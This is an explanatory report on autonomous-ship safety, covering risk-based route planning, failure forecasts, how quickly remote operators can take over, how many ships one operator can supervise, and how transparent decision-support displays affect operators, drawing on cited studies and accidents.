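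| Severity | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0 | No accident, or light contact without damage |
| Marginal | 4 | Cosmetic damage; the voyage can continue |
| Moderate | 16 | Damage to the hull, propeller or rudder; at most minor injuries |
| Critical | 64 | A hull breach, loss of propulsion, serious injuries or a small fuel spill; the ship needs a tug |
| Catastrophic | 256 | Deaths, loss of the ship or a large oil spill |

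The software calculates a risk index for grounding by multiplying each probability by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 256. Suppose the probabilities at one point, from marginal to catastrophic, are 4, 3, 2 and 1 percent. The weighted sum is 4.48 and the index is 0.0175. If the collision index there is 0.05, the combined index is 1 − (1 − 0.0175) × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.067.

The planner builds a tree of possible routes from randomly chosen points, joined by short straight legs. It rejects any leg on which a sampled point has a risk index above 0.15, even if the leg's average is low. From the remaining legs, it looks for the route with the lowest total score, which combines distance, accumulated risk and a penalty for turning. Risk dominates the score at the chosen settings. Leaving turns aside, each metre adds 0.1 plus 90 times the risk index, so the planner would choose a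 route with an index of 0.02 over one with 0.05 even if the lower-risk route were up to about 2.4 times as long.

The simulated ship had the dimensions of the research vessel Gunnerus, which is 36 metres long, and moved at 3 metres per second. Each new plan had to be ready within 16.7 seconds, the time the ship takes to travel 50 metres. One risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds, which leaves time for roughly 88,000 calculations per plan, enough for a tree of about 1,640 points. Doubling the number of points roughly quadruples the calculation time. Over three successive plans, the route and the map of risks changed as another vessel moved through the area. The map can also show the risks of grounding and collision separately, which helps explain the choice of route.

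These results show that the calculation is fast enough to use under way, but not that the routes are safer. Gezer and colleagues set the network's weights themselves and did not calibrate it against accident data, so the index can rank positions but does not give the chance of an accident. If the index were a probability, the limit of 0.15 would allow the ship to pass a point with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

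The simulation is also simplified. The ship keeps a constant speed, other vessels never change course or speed, and the study leaves out the ship's own dynamics. When several vessels are near, the network considers only the one that will pass closest. The planner does not apply the international collision regulations, so it may pass another ship on the side they forbid.

The calculation's biggest gap for forecasting the consequences of a failure is that it never starts with a failure. Loss of propulsion appears in the severity scale as a result of an accident, not as its cause. The network also treats all distances from the shore beyond 150 metres alike, so it could not distinguish the ship one mile out from the ship 1.5 miles out, though this may suit a narrow harbour entrance.

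Researchers could fill the gap without changing the planner, which works with any network that meets a few requirements. Speed would be the difficulty. If each risk calculation included a drift simulation and took 10 milliseconds, the tree would shrink from 1,640 points to about 230. Calculating drift times for the whole area before departure, then updating them with each weather forecast, would avoid much of the slowdown.

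### Failure rates and common causes

The simplest graded forecast multiplies the failure rate by the time at risk, the chance of not recovering and the severity of the outcome. Failure rates for autonomous ships are uncertain because, as Utne and colleagues point out, there is little operational experience with them. If the true failure rate is five times the assumed one, the true risk is five times the forecast at every distance from the shore. But the risk at 1.5 miles out is still about half the risk at one mile, so an operator can trust the comparison more than either risk estimate.

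An error in the restart time does change the comparison. If the mean is 40 minutes instead of 20, the chance of not restarting in time is 47 percent from one mile and 32 percent from 1.5 miles, so the extra half mile reduces the risk by just under a third instead of by half.

A more serious problem is that multiplying probabilities assumes the events are independent, when a common cause can produce several of them. The Viking Sky's engines stopped in the same storm that pushed it towards land and made its anchors drag. Suppose a storm doubles the drift speed in the example to 4 knots and leaves the anchor only a 40 percent chance of holding. The ship 1.5 miles out would have about 22 minutes, and its chance of grounding would rise from 2 percent to about 19 percent. Even that estimate assumes the engineers can restart the engine as quickly as in calm weather.

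RBAT has a related weakness, because analysts studying one function assume that the others, including the power supply, are working. Kvinnesland and colleagues therefore recommend analysing essential functions such as power separately, and they do not count a safeguard that depends on equipment that has already failed. These rules help only if the analysts know which equipment each function and safeguard depends on.

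### Faults that are on no list

Software makes those dependencies harder to find. Two identical controllers protect a ship against a broken circuit board, but both will respond the same way to an input their designers did not expect. A single fault that overwrites part of a computer's memory can also both cause a wrong action and disable the function that should have detected it. Kvinnesland and colleagues suggest combining systems that solve the same problem in different ways, such as position references that work on different principles.

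RBAT's guidewords offer some protection against unknown faults because they describe effects. Analysts can work out what a late steering command would do in a narrow channel without knowing which bug could delay it. They can then check whether an independent system would detect the delay. But they can't say how often such delays will happen, so an online model that needs a probability will have to use a guess.

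For at least seven months, the Dali's crew had supplied two generators with fuel through a flushing pump, which had no backup and could not restart automatically after a blackout. The company's experts ashore had remote monitoring data and were in touch with the crew at least daily, but NTSB found that they did not know the pump was being used this way. A forecast based on the ship's intended fuel system would have shown the pumps restarting automatically. An online model therefore has to be checked against how the crew runs the ship, even when all the sensors are working.

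### Testing a forecast

Serious accidents are so rare that a company cannot test these forecasts quickly. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of grounding on a passage is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 passages without a grounding. A software update partway through could make the earlier passages poor evidence about the new version.

An accident may not show whether an estimate of risk was right, either. After the Baltimore collapse, the NTSB applied an established method for estimating how often a ship would bring down a given bridge, based on the traffic, the layout of the channel and the strength of the piers. The method gave 0.0029 collapses a year for the Key Bridge, or about one in 340 years, which is almost 30 times the accepted limit for such an important bridge. If that rate had applied throughout the bridge's 47 years, it would have had about a 13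 percent chance of collapsing in that time. One collapse is compatible with that estimate, but also with a much higher one.

The parts of a forecast are easier to test than the whole. A crew can stop the engine in open water and compare the ship's drift with the simulation. Companies can collect restart times from real blackouts and record how well anchors hold in different weather. Drills can add data, but they will make recovery look too quick if the engineers already know what has been switched off.

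## Can a remote operator take over in time?

Operators ashore probably respond faster in drills than they would in real failures, because in a drill they expect a failure and are already watching the right ship. In a real failure, the operator may be busy with another ship or may have stopped paying close attention an hour earlier. A forecast that the ship has 20 minutes helps only if the operator can work out what is happening in less time than that.

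### The parts of a takeover

The operator first has to notice the alert, then get to the right workstation or bring up the right ship on the screens. They then have to work out where the ship is, what it is doing, what has failed and what still works before they can choose an action and send a command. The table gives invented times for two operators, and control counts as effective once the first command has reached the ship.

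| Step | Operator already watching the ship | Operator busy with something else |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Reaching the station or switching ships | None | 1 minute |
| Rebuilding the picture | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Deciding what to do | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| Taking control and sending the command | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total | 1 minute 40 seconds | 6 minutes |

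Half of the second operator's six minutes goes on rebuilding the picture, so shortening that step would help more than a faster data link.

The ship's own response is missing from the table because it determines the response deadline. Suppose a ship is sailing at 12 knots towards a blocked channel two nautical miles ahead and needs one mile to stop. It would reach the channel in ten minutes, but the operator has only five, because the ship must start slowing down a mile before it. A heavier ship that needs a mile and a half to stop would leave the operator two and a half minutes.

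Operators find it harder to notice a problem when there is no alert. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project studied whether people ashore can detect dangerous deviations in time. It starts from the fact that autonomous vessels are designed to leave their planned route when they detect a hazard. An operator who sees a ship turn off its route must then work out whether it is avoiding a fishing boat or has a steering fault.

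The last step can also fail, because a command cannot reach a ship that has lost its link. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, examined this risk for remote navigation on inland waterways. It concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as holding a safe position or track by itself.

### Why long monitoring slows people

People who watch automation that works well start to think about other things. *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2022) describes how such operators slide "out of the loop". They are slow to notice a problem and then need considerable time to understand it. Porathe lists three mechanisms behind this, which the human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris identified in 1995.

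The first is a loss of vigilance and growing complacency. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a master's thesis (Arholm, 2019), reviews some of the evidence. In a classic 1950 experiment, people watched a clock hand that occasionally skipped a second, and their performance fell sharply after half an hour. Later studies found that people miss more automation failures when the automation is more reliable, so the operator of a more reliable ship may be less likely to catch the failures that still occur. In a maritime study with 12 participants, all but one of those without special training missed a failure that triggered no alarm.

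Endsley and Kiris's second mechanism is the switch from an active to a passive role. Someone steering a ship constantly predicts how it will respond to the rudder, and notices when it responds differently. An operator who only watches the ship on a screen doesn't need to make those predictions, and so has nothing to compare its behaviour with.

The third is a change in the quality or form of feedback. Suppose one of a ship's two propellers gradually loses thrust and the autopilot applies more and more rudder to keep the ship straight. A person at the wheel would know that the ship now needs ten degrees of rudder to hold its course. A supervisor who sees only the heading would notice nothing until the rudder reached its limit and the ship began to turn.

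Porathe, citing a design handbook by Endsley and Debra Jones, notes that this third problem is the easiest to remedy with better information. Showing the rudder angle beside the heading would reveal the lost thrust. Better information helps less with the first two problems. An alert can regain an operator's attention, but only for failures that the system detects, and watching a richer display is still passive. Giving the operator real work, such as approving each change of route, would address the passive role more directly, but it would take time that a centre may have planned to spend on other ships.

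### What captains remember

Captains of ordinary merchant ships already take over in this way. A junior officer keeps the watch while the captain is elsewhere on board, and calls the captain to the bridge when something goes wrong. From the captain's point of view, the ship has been running by itself until then.

*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, September 2025) used this similarity in an online survey of 47 master mariners. Of these, 38 remembered emergency calls, about 11 each on average. The masters estimated that they need an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes for routine calls. Their estimates had almost no correlation with their experience.

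The researchers also asked the masters about their most recent and most stressful emergency calls. In the most recent, they took 3.2 minutes on average and had 10.3 minutes available. In the most stressful, they took 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. Collision avoidance was the most common subject of the stressful calls, and Wróbel and colleagues suggest that officers may have called too late, which would have left the masters less time to respond.

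A design has to work for slow takeovers as well as typical ones, although the averages leave a comfortable margin of five minutes even in the stressful cases. Nine of the 47 masters said they needed five minutes in an emergency. With a four-minute deadline, at least those nine would be late, although the average master would not. A container ship travelling at a modest 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. The longest emergency estimate was ten minutes, and the longest for a routine call was 30.

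A remote operator doesn't have to walk to the bridge, but also has no officer waiting there to hand over to them. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters found the officer's handover effective. Only 18 found the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment effective, and 11 found them ineffective. An officer can explain what has already been tried and what looks odd, whereas an operator taking over from software has, at least at first, only what the software reports.

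It is unclear how much time a remote operator would save by not having to walk to the bridge. The questionnaire asked how long it takes to reach the bridge and gain awareness, but Wróbel and colleagues later write that the answers do not account for the walk. If the average of 2.9 minutes includes a one-minute walk, a seated operator might need about two minutes. If it excludes the walk, the full 2.9 minutes is spent understanding the situation.

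The answers are also recollections of calls that nobody timed. The invitation asked people to pass it on, so the response rate is unknown, and the 47 volunteers may not be typical. The survey is still useful evidence that experienced people need minutes rather than seconds when they are called to an emergency without preparation.

When Wróbel and colleagues asked masters for the usual reasons they were called, those who had been called to a fire did not mention it. They brought it up only when asked about their most stressful call. Designers who list the failures to prepare for by asking seafarers what normally goes wrong could miss some of the worst cases.

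### What a simulator measured

The most detailed measurements come from the Shore Control Lab at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) tested 32 people, half licensed navigators and half regular video gamers, as they supervised a simulated milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre-wide canal in Trondheim.

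After the participant had watched for either 5 or 30 minutes, a boat approached and the ferry stopped to let it pass. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat, approaching at about 5 knots. The participant had either 20 or 60 seconds to take manual control before the collision. The system only sometimes gave a warning and asked for a takeover.

With 60 seconds, everyone took control before the collision, whatever the other conditions. The table shows the results with 20 seconds.

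| What the participant supervised | In time with a warning | In time without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, fewer than ten boats nearby | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries, 15 boats nearby | 75% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on a handful of attempts, so one person could change it a lot. The overall pattern is more reliable. Available time had the clearest statistical effect on whether people took over in time, and the warning and the complexity of the task also had significant effects. The researchers increased the number of ferries and the amount of traffic together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

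The criterion for a timely takeover was also lenient, since pressing the button any time before the collision counted. Cheng and colleagues therefore judged quality separately, calling a takeover adequate if both boats were still further away than the combined length of boat and ferry, about 15 metres, when the participant took control. A boat at 5 knots covers that distance in six seconds, so a participant who took control three seconds before impact counted as timely but had little chance of doing anything useful.

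The researchers combined the two measures in a probability model based on their results. With 20 seconds available, the chance of an adequate takeover is 20 percent. With 60 seconds it is 69 percent, because everyone pressed the button in time but almost a third did so when a boat was already too close. Collisions after a takeover were rare. There were three in the whole data set, compared with ten before the operator had taken over.

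The length of the watch made less difference than the theory suggests. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports that longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. It appears to cover the same 32 people, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. In Cheng and colleagues' results, people who had watched for 30 minutes kept a safe distance from both boats after taking control more often than those who had watched for five, but with so few attempts, that difference may be chance.

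The best maritime experiment so far supports giving operators more time and a warning much more strongly than it supports shortening their watches. It does not refute Endsley and Kiris, because half an hour is short compared with a watch of several hours, and volunteers in a laboratory know that something will probably happen.

For a person already at the controls, with a hazard that is easy to see, the experiment supports Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate of less than a minute. Christensen and colleagues cite a similar early result for highly automated inland vessels, where takeovers can be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. But none of the ferry's supervisors had to find out why a generator had stopped or whether it was safe to restart. For a machinery failure on a large ship, the captains' figure of three minutes is probably a better starting point, and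 it may be too short.

### The drone that had not landed

An operator can also take over within seconds and make the situation worse. On 13 June 2018, a crew at West Wales Airport lost a Watchkeeper, a military surveillance drone, during a training flight. They were working from a ground control station, much as a ship's operators would work from a remote operations centre. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues used the official accident report and advice from four specialists to reconstruct what the crew believed at each moment.

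The drone was landing automatically in a gusty crosswind. It touched the runway and drifted onto the grass, but its landing system did not detect contact with the ground. The system therefore abandoned the landing and started to climb for another attempt, as designed.

The crew thought the drone had landed. Air traffic control had just reported that it was down, and the grass in the video seemed still. They also knew from trials that the drone lost speed quickly on grass, so they had to cut the engine fast if it left the runway. One pilot ordered a manual abort, but the system had aborted by itself a few seconds earlier and the drone did not respond. Two seconds later the pilot cut the engine. The drone was 40 feet up, and it glided across a road into a tree.

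A display in front of the crew showed an alert that the drone's landing had been aborted, and the altitude and rate of climb would have confirmed it. But the alert was easy to miss, and the crew were looking at the video. The video was a poor guide to the landing because they had turned the camera to face backwards to protect it from insects and debris. One pilot had already reported a drift to the left when the drone was drifting right.

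The drone's crew were paying close attention to the wrong source, and each new piece of information seemed to fit what they already believed. They had almost no time to check, because only about six seconds passed between the missed ground contact and the decision to cut the engine. The control station had enough staff, with five people including two flying the drone, and the crew had not spent hours idle.

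An operator could make a similar mistake with a ship. Suppose a ship loses one of its two engines in a fjord and automatically turns towards a sheltered anchorage. An operator who has missed the message might see on camera that the ship is turning towards the shore and take this for a steering failure. If the operator overrides the turn, the ship loses its best fallback state. The operator needs to know the purpose of the ship's manoeuvre as well as what has failed.

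Lynch and colleagues point out that ships move more slowly than aircraft, so decisions are generally less urgent, but a ship's inertia means that they have to be made earlier. They analysed one accident, so they cannot show how often remote crews make such mistakes, but they cite a review of 68 US military drone accidents between 2011 and 2014 in which errors of judgement or decision made up about a fifth of the causal factors.

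### How many ships can one person watch?

The best-known figure for the number of ships per operator is six. It comes from MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned merchant ships that ran from 2012 to 2015. Porathe, who was responsible for the project's work on the control centre, explains that the design had about 100 ships supervised from three rooms, each with six operators and one supervisor. Each operator was to spend ten minutes on each ship in turn, checking some key readings, and return to it once an hour, which allowed for six ships.

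The figure of six ships per operator was meant for open ocean with very little traffic, and operators would have had fewer ships in busier waters. It comes from dividing an hour by ten minutes per ship, not from measuring how many emergencies a person can handle. Arholm divides the hour differently, into five minutes of active checking per ship followed by 30 minutes of watching all six, and notes that MUNIN's report does not explain how the number was tested. Porathe now thinks the number should vary with the traffic, the weather, the condition of the ships and the operator's workload.

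Visits like these help an operator stay familiar with each ship, but they are a slow way to find faults. A change that doesn't set off an alert would go unseen for about 21 minutes on average, and for up to 50 if it happens just after a visit. The scheme therefore still depends on the ships to detect their own problems.

Arholm tested an early version of a control-centre interface with 13 men, who each watched one, three or six simulated vessels. Those with three or six reported less awareness of the situation and a higher workload than those with one. This is weak evidence about how many vessels an operator should watch, because each group had only four or five people and the interface was unfinished. The result is consistent with the Norwegian ferry experiment, where operators did worst with three ferries and no warning.

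Neither experiment shows that one person can safely supervise several ships. In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published demonstration of one operator robustly supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. Massterly's three-ship trial, with bridge crews still aboard, has since shown that one person can follow several ships in normal operation.

Taking over in time is hard when two ships need the same operator at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that each ship sails 8,000 hours a year and needs its operator's full attention for half an hour once every 100 hours. An operating position with three ships then has 240 of these half-hour periods a year. During each one, there is about a 1 percent chance that another ship will also need the operator, which comes to about 2.4 overlaps a year. With six ships, there are 480 periods, each with about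 a 2.5 percent chance of an overlap, or about 12 overlaps a year. Doubling the number of ships therefore produces five times as many overlaps.

This calculation assumes that the ships' problems are independent, like a leaking pump on one ship and a fishing fleet near another. A storm over all the ships, a fault in shared software or a power cut at the centre would cause many more calls to coincide. A centre that plans for two overlaps a year could then get calls from three ships within the same minute.

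A colleague can take the second ship, which is one reason to put several operators in the same room. But that colleague starts without knowing the ship's situation, and so is closer to the operator in the table who needs six minutes than to the one who needs less than two. Somebody also has to watch the first operator's remaining ships. A spare operator who loosely follows all the ships might take over faster, but could lose vigilance like anyone else who spends most of the day watching.

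Even one ship can create more work than one person can handle. Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, ran an exercise with an uncrewed river ferry in which a person fell overboard, a fire broke out, the passengers had to evacuate and the ferry lost its link to shore. Professional rescuers took part, along with people playing the operator and the passengers. An operator in that position has to guide frightened passengers, brief the rescue services and control the ferry until the link fails, so they can't be expected to supervise a second ferry as well.

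### Four minutes or twenty-four

Suppose a ship blacks out in a narrow channel four minutes before its response deadline, and the busy operator needs six minutes to take over. The first command would arrive two minutes too late. The allocation rule requires the longest takeover to fit within the time available, so this operator cannot be the safeguard. Either the ship has to respond by itself, or the voyage plan has to keep it out of that situation.

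Suppose the ship had raised an alert 20 minutes earlier, when the first of its two generators stopped. The operator would have learned from it that losing the second one in the channel ahead would leave only four minutes to respond. There would then have been 24 minutes until the same deadline. Taking over would still have needed six, leaving 18, which is long enough to slow down, turn back before the channel or wait for a tug 15 minutes away.

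| | Alert at the blackout | Alert 20 minutes earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the response deadline | 4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Takeover time | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time left to act | None; 2 minutes late | 18 minutes |

The early alert also helps if the operator decides to continue, perhaps because the wind makes turning back more dangerous. An operator who stays with the ship already understands its situation when the second generator stops. Like the faster operator in the first table, who needs 1 minute and 40 seconds, this operator can meet even the four-minute deadline. The benefit is lost if the operator decides that the ship can carry on and goes back to the other two ships.

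In a centre that shares operators between ships, an early alert may therefore occupy one operator with a single ship for half an hour, even though nothing further has failed and probably nothing will. A company that bases its staffing only on actual emergencies will have too few operators to handle these alerts as well.

Some failures come with less than 20 minutes' notice, as the Dali's blackout showed. But before a ship leaves port, a centre can use the chart to work out where a loss of power would leave too little time for an operator who is busy elsewhere to respond. It can then assign someone to watch only that ship while it passes through those areas.

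If such stretches make up a tenth of each voyage and the three ships' timetables are unrelated, then while one ship is in a critical stretch, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of the others is too. The centre could reduce that chance by delaying a departure or slowing a ship, or it could have a second operator ready for those hours. None of these measures would help where even an attentive operator needs longer than the deadline to take over.

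## Does more information lead to better decisions?

When a busy operator takes over a ship, working out its current situation can take longer than any other step. Extra information could shorten that step by saving the operator some of the thinking, or lengthen it by adding more to read. Experiments with navigators have found that extra information improved understanding but slowed reading.

### Working out what operators need

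Goal-directed task analysis is one way to find out what operators need. Researchers ask experienced people what they are trying to achieve, break each goal into decisions, and list what a person must perceive, understand and predict to make each decision. Koen van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators in this way for *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on collision avoidance.

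Engine rooms have had less attention. In *Situation awareness information requirement for marine engine room monitoring*, Han, Abeysiriwardhane and colleagues (2025) worked with 31 experts, who averaged almost ten years at sea, to analyse what engineers do. The resulting lists of the information engineers need cover nine types of machine and twelve systems. Many of the items are simple readings, but engineers have to combine them. For example, a rising exhaust temperature may be harmless if the engine's load has just gone up, but worrying if it hasn't.

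Conventional engine-room displays are designed for an engineer who is nearby and can go and look. An operator ashore who has only a copy of those displays therefore misses whatever the engineer would have found out in person. Adding sensors to replace the engineer's eyes, ears and nose gives the operator even more readings to combine, which Han and colleagues think is highly likely to make situation awareness worse. They suggest showing more of what the readings mean and what will follow from them.

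Walking through a scenario can reveal needs that people forget to mention in interviews. Twelve people, including mariners, engineers and designers, did this online for an early version of the milliAmpere2 ferry's shore control interface. In their scenario, a half-sunken log blocks the ferry, which stops, holds position and notifies the operator. The group discussed how the operator would learn of each event and might misunderstand it, and which wrong decisions could follow.

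They found messages appeared in a lower corner of the screen, where an operator could miss them. They also wanted a box drawn around the object that had stopped the ferry, so that the operator would not mistake something else for it. Nobody had settled when the operator must intervene, or who would collect the passengers once the ferry had anchored. A better display can't help an operator choose the next step if the company has not planned one.

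The session lasted two hours and covered one scenario, and none of the participants had worked as a remote operator of such a ferry. It was a quick way to find gaps in a design, but it could not show how often each gap would cause problems.

*Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions* (Hasbullah and Theotokatos, 2025) uses a method that traces accidents to commands that are missing, wrong or badly timed. An operator may send no command because information arrives late, or the wrong command because the display is confusing. In one of the paper's scenarios, an engine fails because nobody noticed its critical condition. In another, the operator wants to take control but the interface does not allow it.

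One of their countermeasures is to make operators confirm the information before they carry out a critical action. This guards against misreading but takes time, so operators could avoid a wrong command but issue the correct one late. Their analysis uses a simplified system and secondary data, so it provides a list of things to check but no error rates.

The needs that these methods uncover can be summarized as six questions. The table gives the answers for the ship that loses one of its two generators 20 minutes before reaching a narrow channel.

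| What the operator needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| What has failed? | Generator 1 has stopped after overheating |
| What still works? | Generator 2, the steering gear, the anchors and the link |
| What could happen next? | If generator 2 stops in the channel, the ship will lose propulsion and steering |
| By when must someone act? | Within 20 minutes to stay out of the channel; within 4 minutes of a blackout inside it |
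| What will the ship do by itself? | Slow down now, and anchor if the power fails |
| What can the operator do? | Turn back, wait for a tug, or continue with the anchor ready |

An ordinary alarm system shows what has failed, and an engineer with enough time can work out what still works. Answering the other questions requires a forecast or knowledge of the software's planned actions. Madsen and Kim (2024), in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, stress that alternatives to the system's decision should also be easy for the operator to carry out.

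### What 34 navigators understood

Most experiments on whether such information helps have dealt with traffic, not machinery. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023) describes how to turn navigators' needs into layers of information about what the system has perceived, how it reasons, what it has decided and what it plans to do. Van de Merwe developed displays from such layers in workshops with five navigators.

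Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, then tested displays of this kind on 34 navigators. The navigators interpreted information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and displays at four levels of transparency. For example, a less transparent display might show only that the ship will turn 20 degrees to starboard, while a more transparent one might add that the ship is giving way to a ferry and will pass 500 metres behind it.

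Greater transparency improved situation awareness and did not increase mental workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions. Complex traffic reduced awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency, except that navigators who could see more of the system's reasoning still understood it well.

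That exception is encouraging, because a supervisor most needs to understand the system when the situation is complicated. The extra reading time matters more when there is less warning. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read uses less than 1 percent of a 20-minute warning, but half of the 20 seconds that some participants had in the ferry experiment at NTNU. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful about extending the principle to time-critical uses. An explanation of what the next failure would do is therefore much more useful before that failure than during it.

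The experiment measured how well navigators understood the system, which is not quite the same as how well they make decisions. An operator may fully understand why the ship is turning and still not notice that the turn is a mistake.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. They gave nautical students and licensed navigators labels, diagrams and simulations that explained what a collision avoidance system was doing. They measured awareness by pausing a simulation and asking participants what was going on. Participants preferred the displays that helped them predict what would happen next, but the added layers of information did not improve awareness at every level.

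Madsen and colleagues also saw a tendency towards passive decision-making. This fits Endsley and Kiris's account of how people lose track of what automation is doing, since someone who receives a finished plan has less reason to form their own. A display that operators like can therefore still make them less likely to question the system.

### Explaining a manoeuvre by comparison

A display can save reading time by explaining only why the system chose one action over another. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a display for a collision avoidance planner. The planner adds up seven penalties for each possible manoeuvre and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. These include penalties for collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations, and departures from the planned course and speed.

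The display compares the chosen manoeuvre with the original route and with one other option, such as a turn to port. Each comparison shows only the part of the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre has the largest advantage. The table gives an example with invented costs and leaves out the other parts.

| Part of the cost | Proposed turn | Original route | Advantage of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 9 | 7 |
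| Breach of the regulations | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Departure from planned course | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The turn's largest advantage is a lower collision risk, so the explanation focuses on that. It gives the distance at which the ship would pass the other vessel, because a planner score of 2 or 9 would mean nothing to a navigator. The software also runs the planner on predicted future positions, so the explanation appears before the turn is due.

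Four experienced deck officers watched videos of four simulated encounters involving an 8-metre boat, and accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. They could pause and rewind the videos. They rated the comparisons as useful for understanding the system, but their answers about reacting quickly suggested a higher workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first, simple encounter because the path on the chart was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

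Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations only on request or in complex encounters. They also warn that the officers may have liked the display partly because it was new. The study had only four officers and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the explanations improved decisions.

The third encounter, in which two vessels approached head-on, is more informative than the ratings. Three of the four officers declined the proposed manoeuvre. They wanted to call the other vessels and agree on a different manoeuvre that would break a collision rule. The planner could not communicate with other ships, so this option was not among those it compared. The officers wanted an answer from the other vessels, which more detail about the planner's reasoning would not have given them.

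The method could also encourage over-trust because, by definition, it explains a choice only with costs on which that choice does better. The explanation in the table, for example, would not tell the operator that the turn takes the ship further off course. That omission is small for a short detour, but if a damaged ship proposed to anchor because holding position would overload its last generator, the operator would also need to know that the anchor might drag. Adding the main disadvantage to each comparison would make the explanation fairer, but would give the operator another line to read.

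### An engaged autopilot

On 5 October 2024 HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy dive and survey ship, ran onto a reef off the Samoan island of Upolu. It later caught fire and sank, but all 75 people aboard survived. The navy's court of inquiry found that the crew had mistakenly left the autopilot on. When the ship did not respond to their attempts to change direction, they thought the thruster controls had failed.

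The ship's failure to turn was consistent with both explanations, so the crew could not have learned which was right by watching the ship more closely. They needed information that would differ depending on which explanation was right. In an invented example, the two explanations seem equally likely, and thruster temperatures are normal in 95 percent of cases where someone has left the autopilot on and in 70 percent of control failures. Normal temperatures would then raise the chance that the autopilot is on from 50 percent to only 58 percent. An indicator that shows the autopilot's state correctly 99 times out of 100 would raise it to 99 percent if it showed the autopilot was on.

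The bridge already had a panel that showed whether the autopilot was on. Standard procedure for a suspected loss of thruster control was to check that the ship was under manual control, but the crew did not. The Watchkeeper drone's crew had similarly overlooked an alert that the landing had been aborted. In both cases the display already showed the decisive information, which was a single line about what the automation was doing.

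A remote operator has more modes to keep track of, because the ship's own software, a person on board or another workstation ashore may be in control. If the ship does not respond to a command, the operator has to rule out all of these before concluding that the steering has failed. The display should therefore show who or what is in control before it gives details of the machinery.

Research on other complex systems offers some support for this priority. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, concluded that transparency may be a powerful remedy when automation influences individual components without the operator seeing it. An autopilot that holds a heading against the crew's wishes is one example. They were more cautious about transparency for automation that acts as an agent, such as software that plans a route and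 proposes it to the operator.

### Trusting a forecast too much or too little

A forecast can look more certain than it is. In the drift example, the 11 percent chance of grounding nearly triples if the mean restart time is 40 minutes instead of 20. A screen that shows only "11%" doesn't show that the figure depends on a guess about the restart time. An operator who accepts the figure may stay closer to the shore than they would have with no forecast.

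Showing operators the uncertainty in a prediction can create new problems. In one experiment outside shipping, people became more aware of the situation when they saw an automated agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but this improvement disappeared when the display also included uncertainty. In another, ambiguous information in an agent's reasoning encouraged complacent behaviour. A plain range, such as "30 to 60 minutes to the shore", might work better than a probability with a margin of error, but this needs testing.

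People can also trust advice less when they see what it might lead to. In *Trust in an autonomous agent for predictive maintenance*, Simon, Rauffet and colleagues tested software that predicts the condition of a ship's machinery and proposes bringing maintenance forward or postponing it. The display could show the software's reliability, the possible outcomes of its advice, or both. In preliminary results from 2022, participants accepted less of the advice when the display included these risks.

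*Effects of agent transparency and situation criticality upon human-autonomy trust* (Simon, Rauffet and Guerin, 2024) reports a later experiment that varied how critical the situation was. In that experiment, showing projected consequences lowered acceptance when criticality was high. Trust also predicted people's decisions, and their perception of risk altered the effect of trust.

As with overriding an automatic response, rejecting more advice helps only if enough of it is wrong. Suppose ten out of 100 proposals are wrong. An operator who accepts them all makes ten mistakes, while one who rejects seven of the wrong proposals but also 13 right ones makes 16.

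The second operator may still do better if some mistakes do more harm than others. If postponing a vital repair does ten times as much harm as doing an unnecessary one, and every wrong proposal is to postpone a vital repair, the first operator's mistakes do 100 units of harm and the second's do 43. Measuring only how often people accept advice in an experiment cannot show whether they have become better at judging it.

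### When extra information has helped

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews 17 articles from safety-critical fields on how transparency affects the people who use automation. Reviews of this research are generally favourable, finding that greater transparency can go with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a higher perceived workload.

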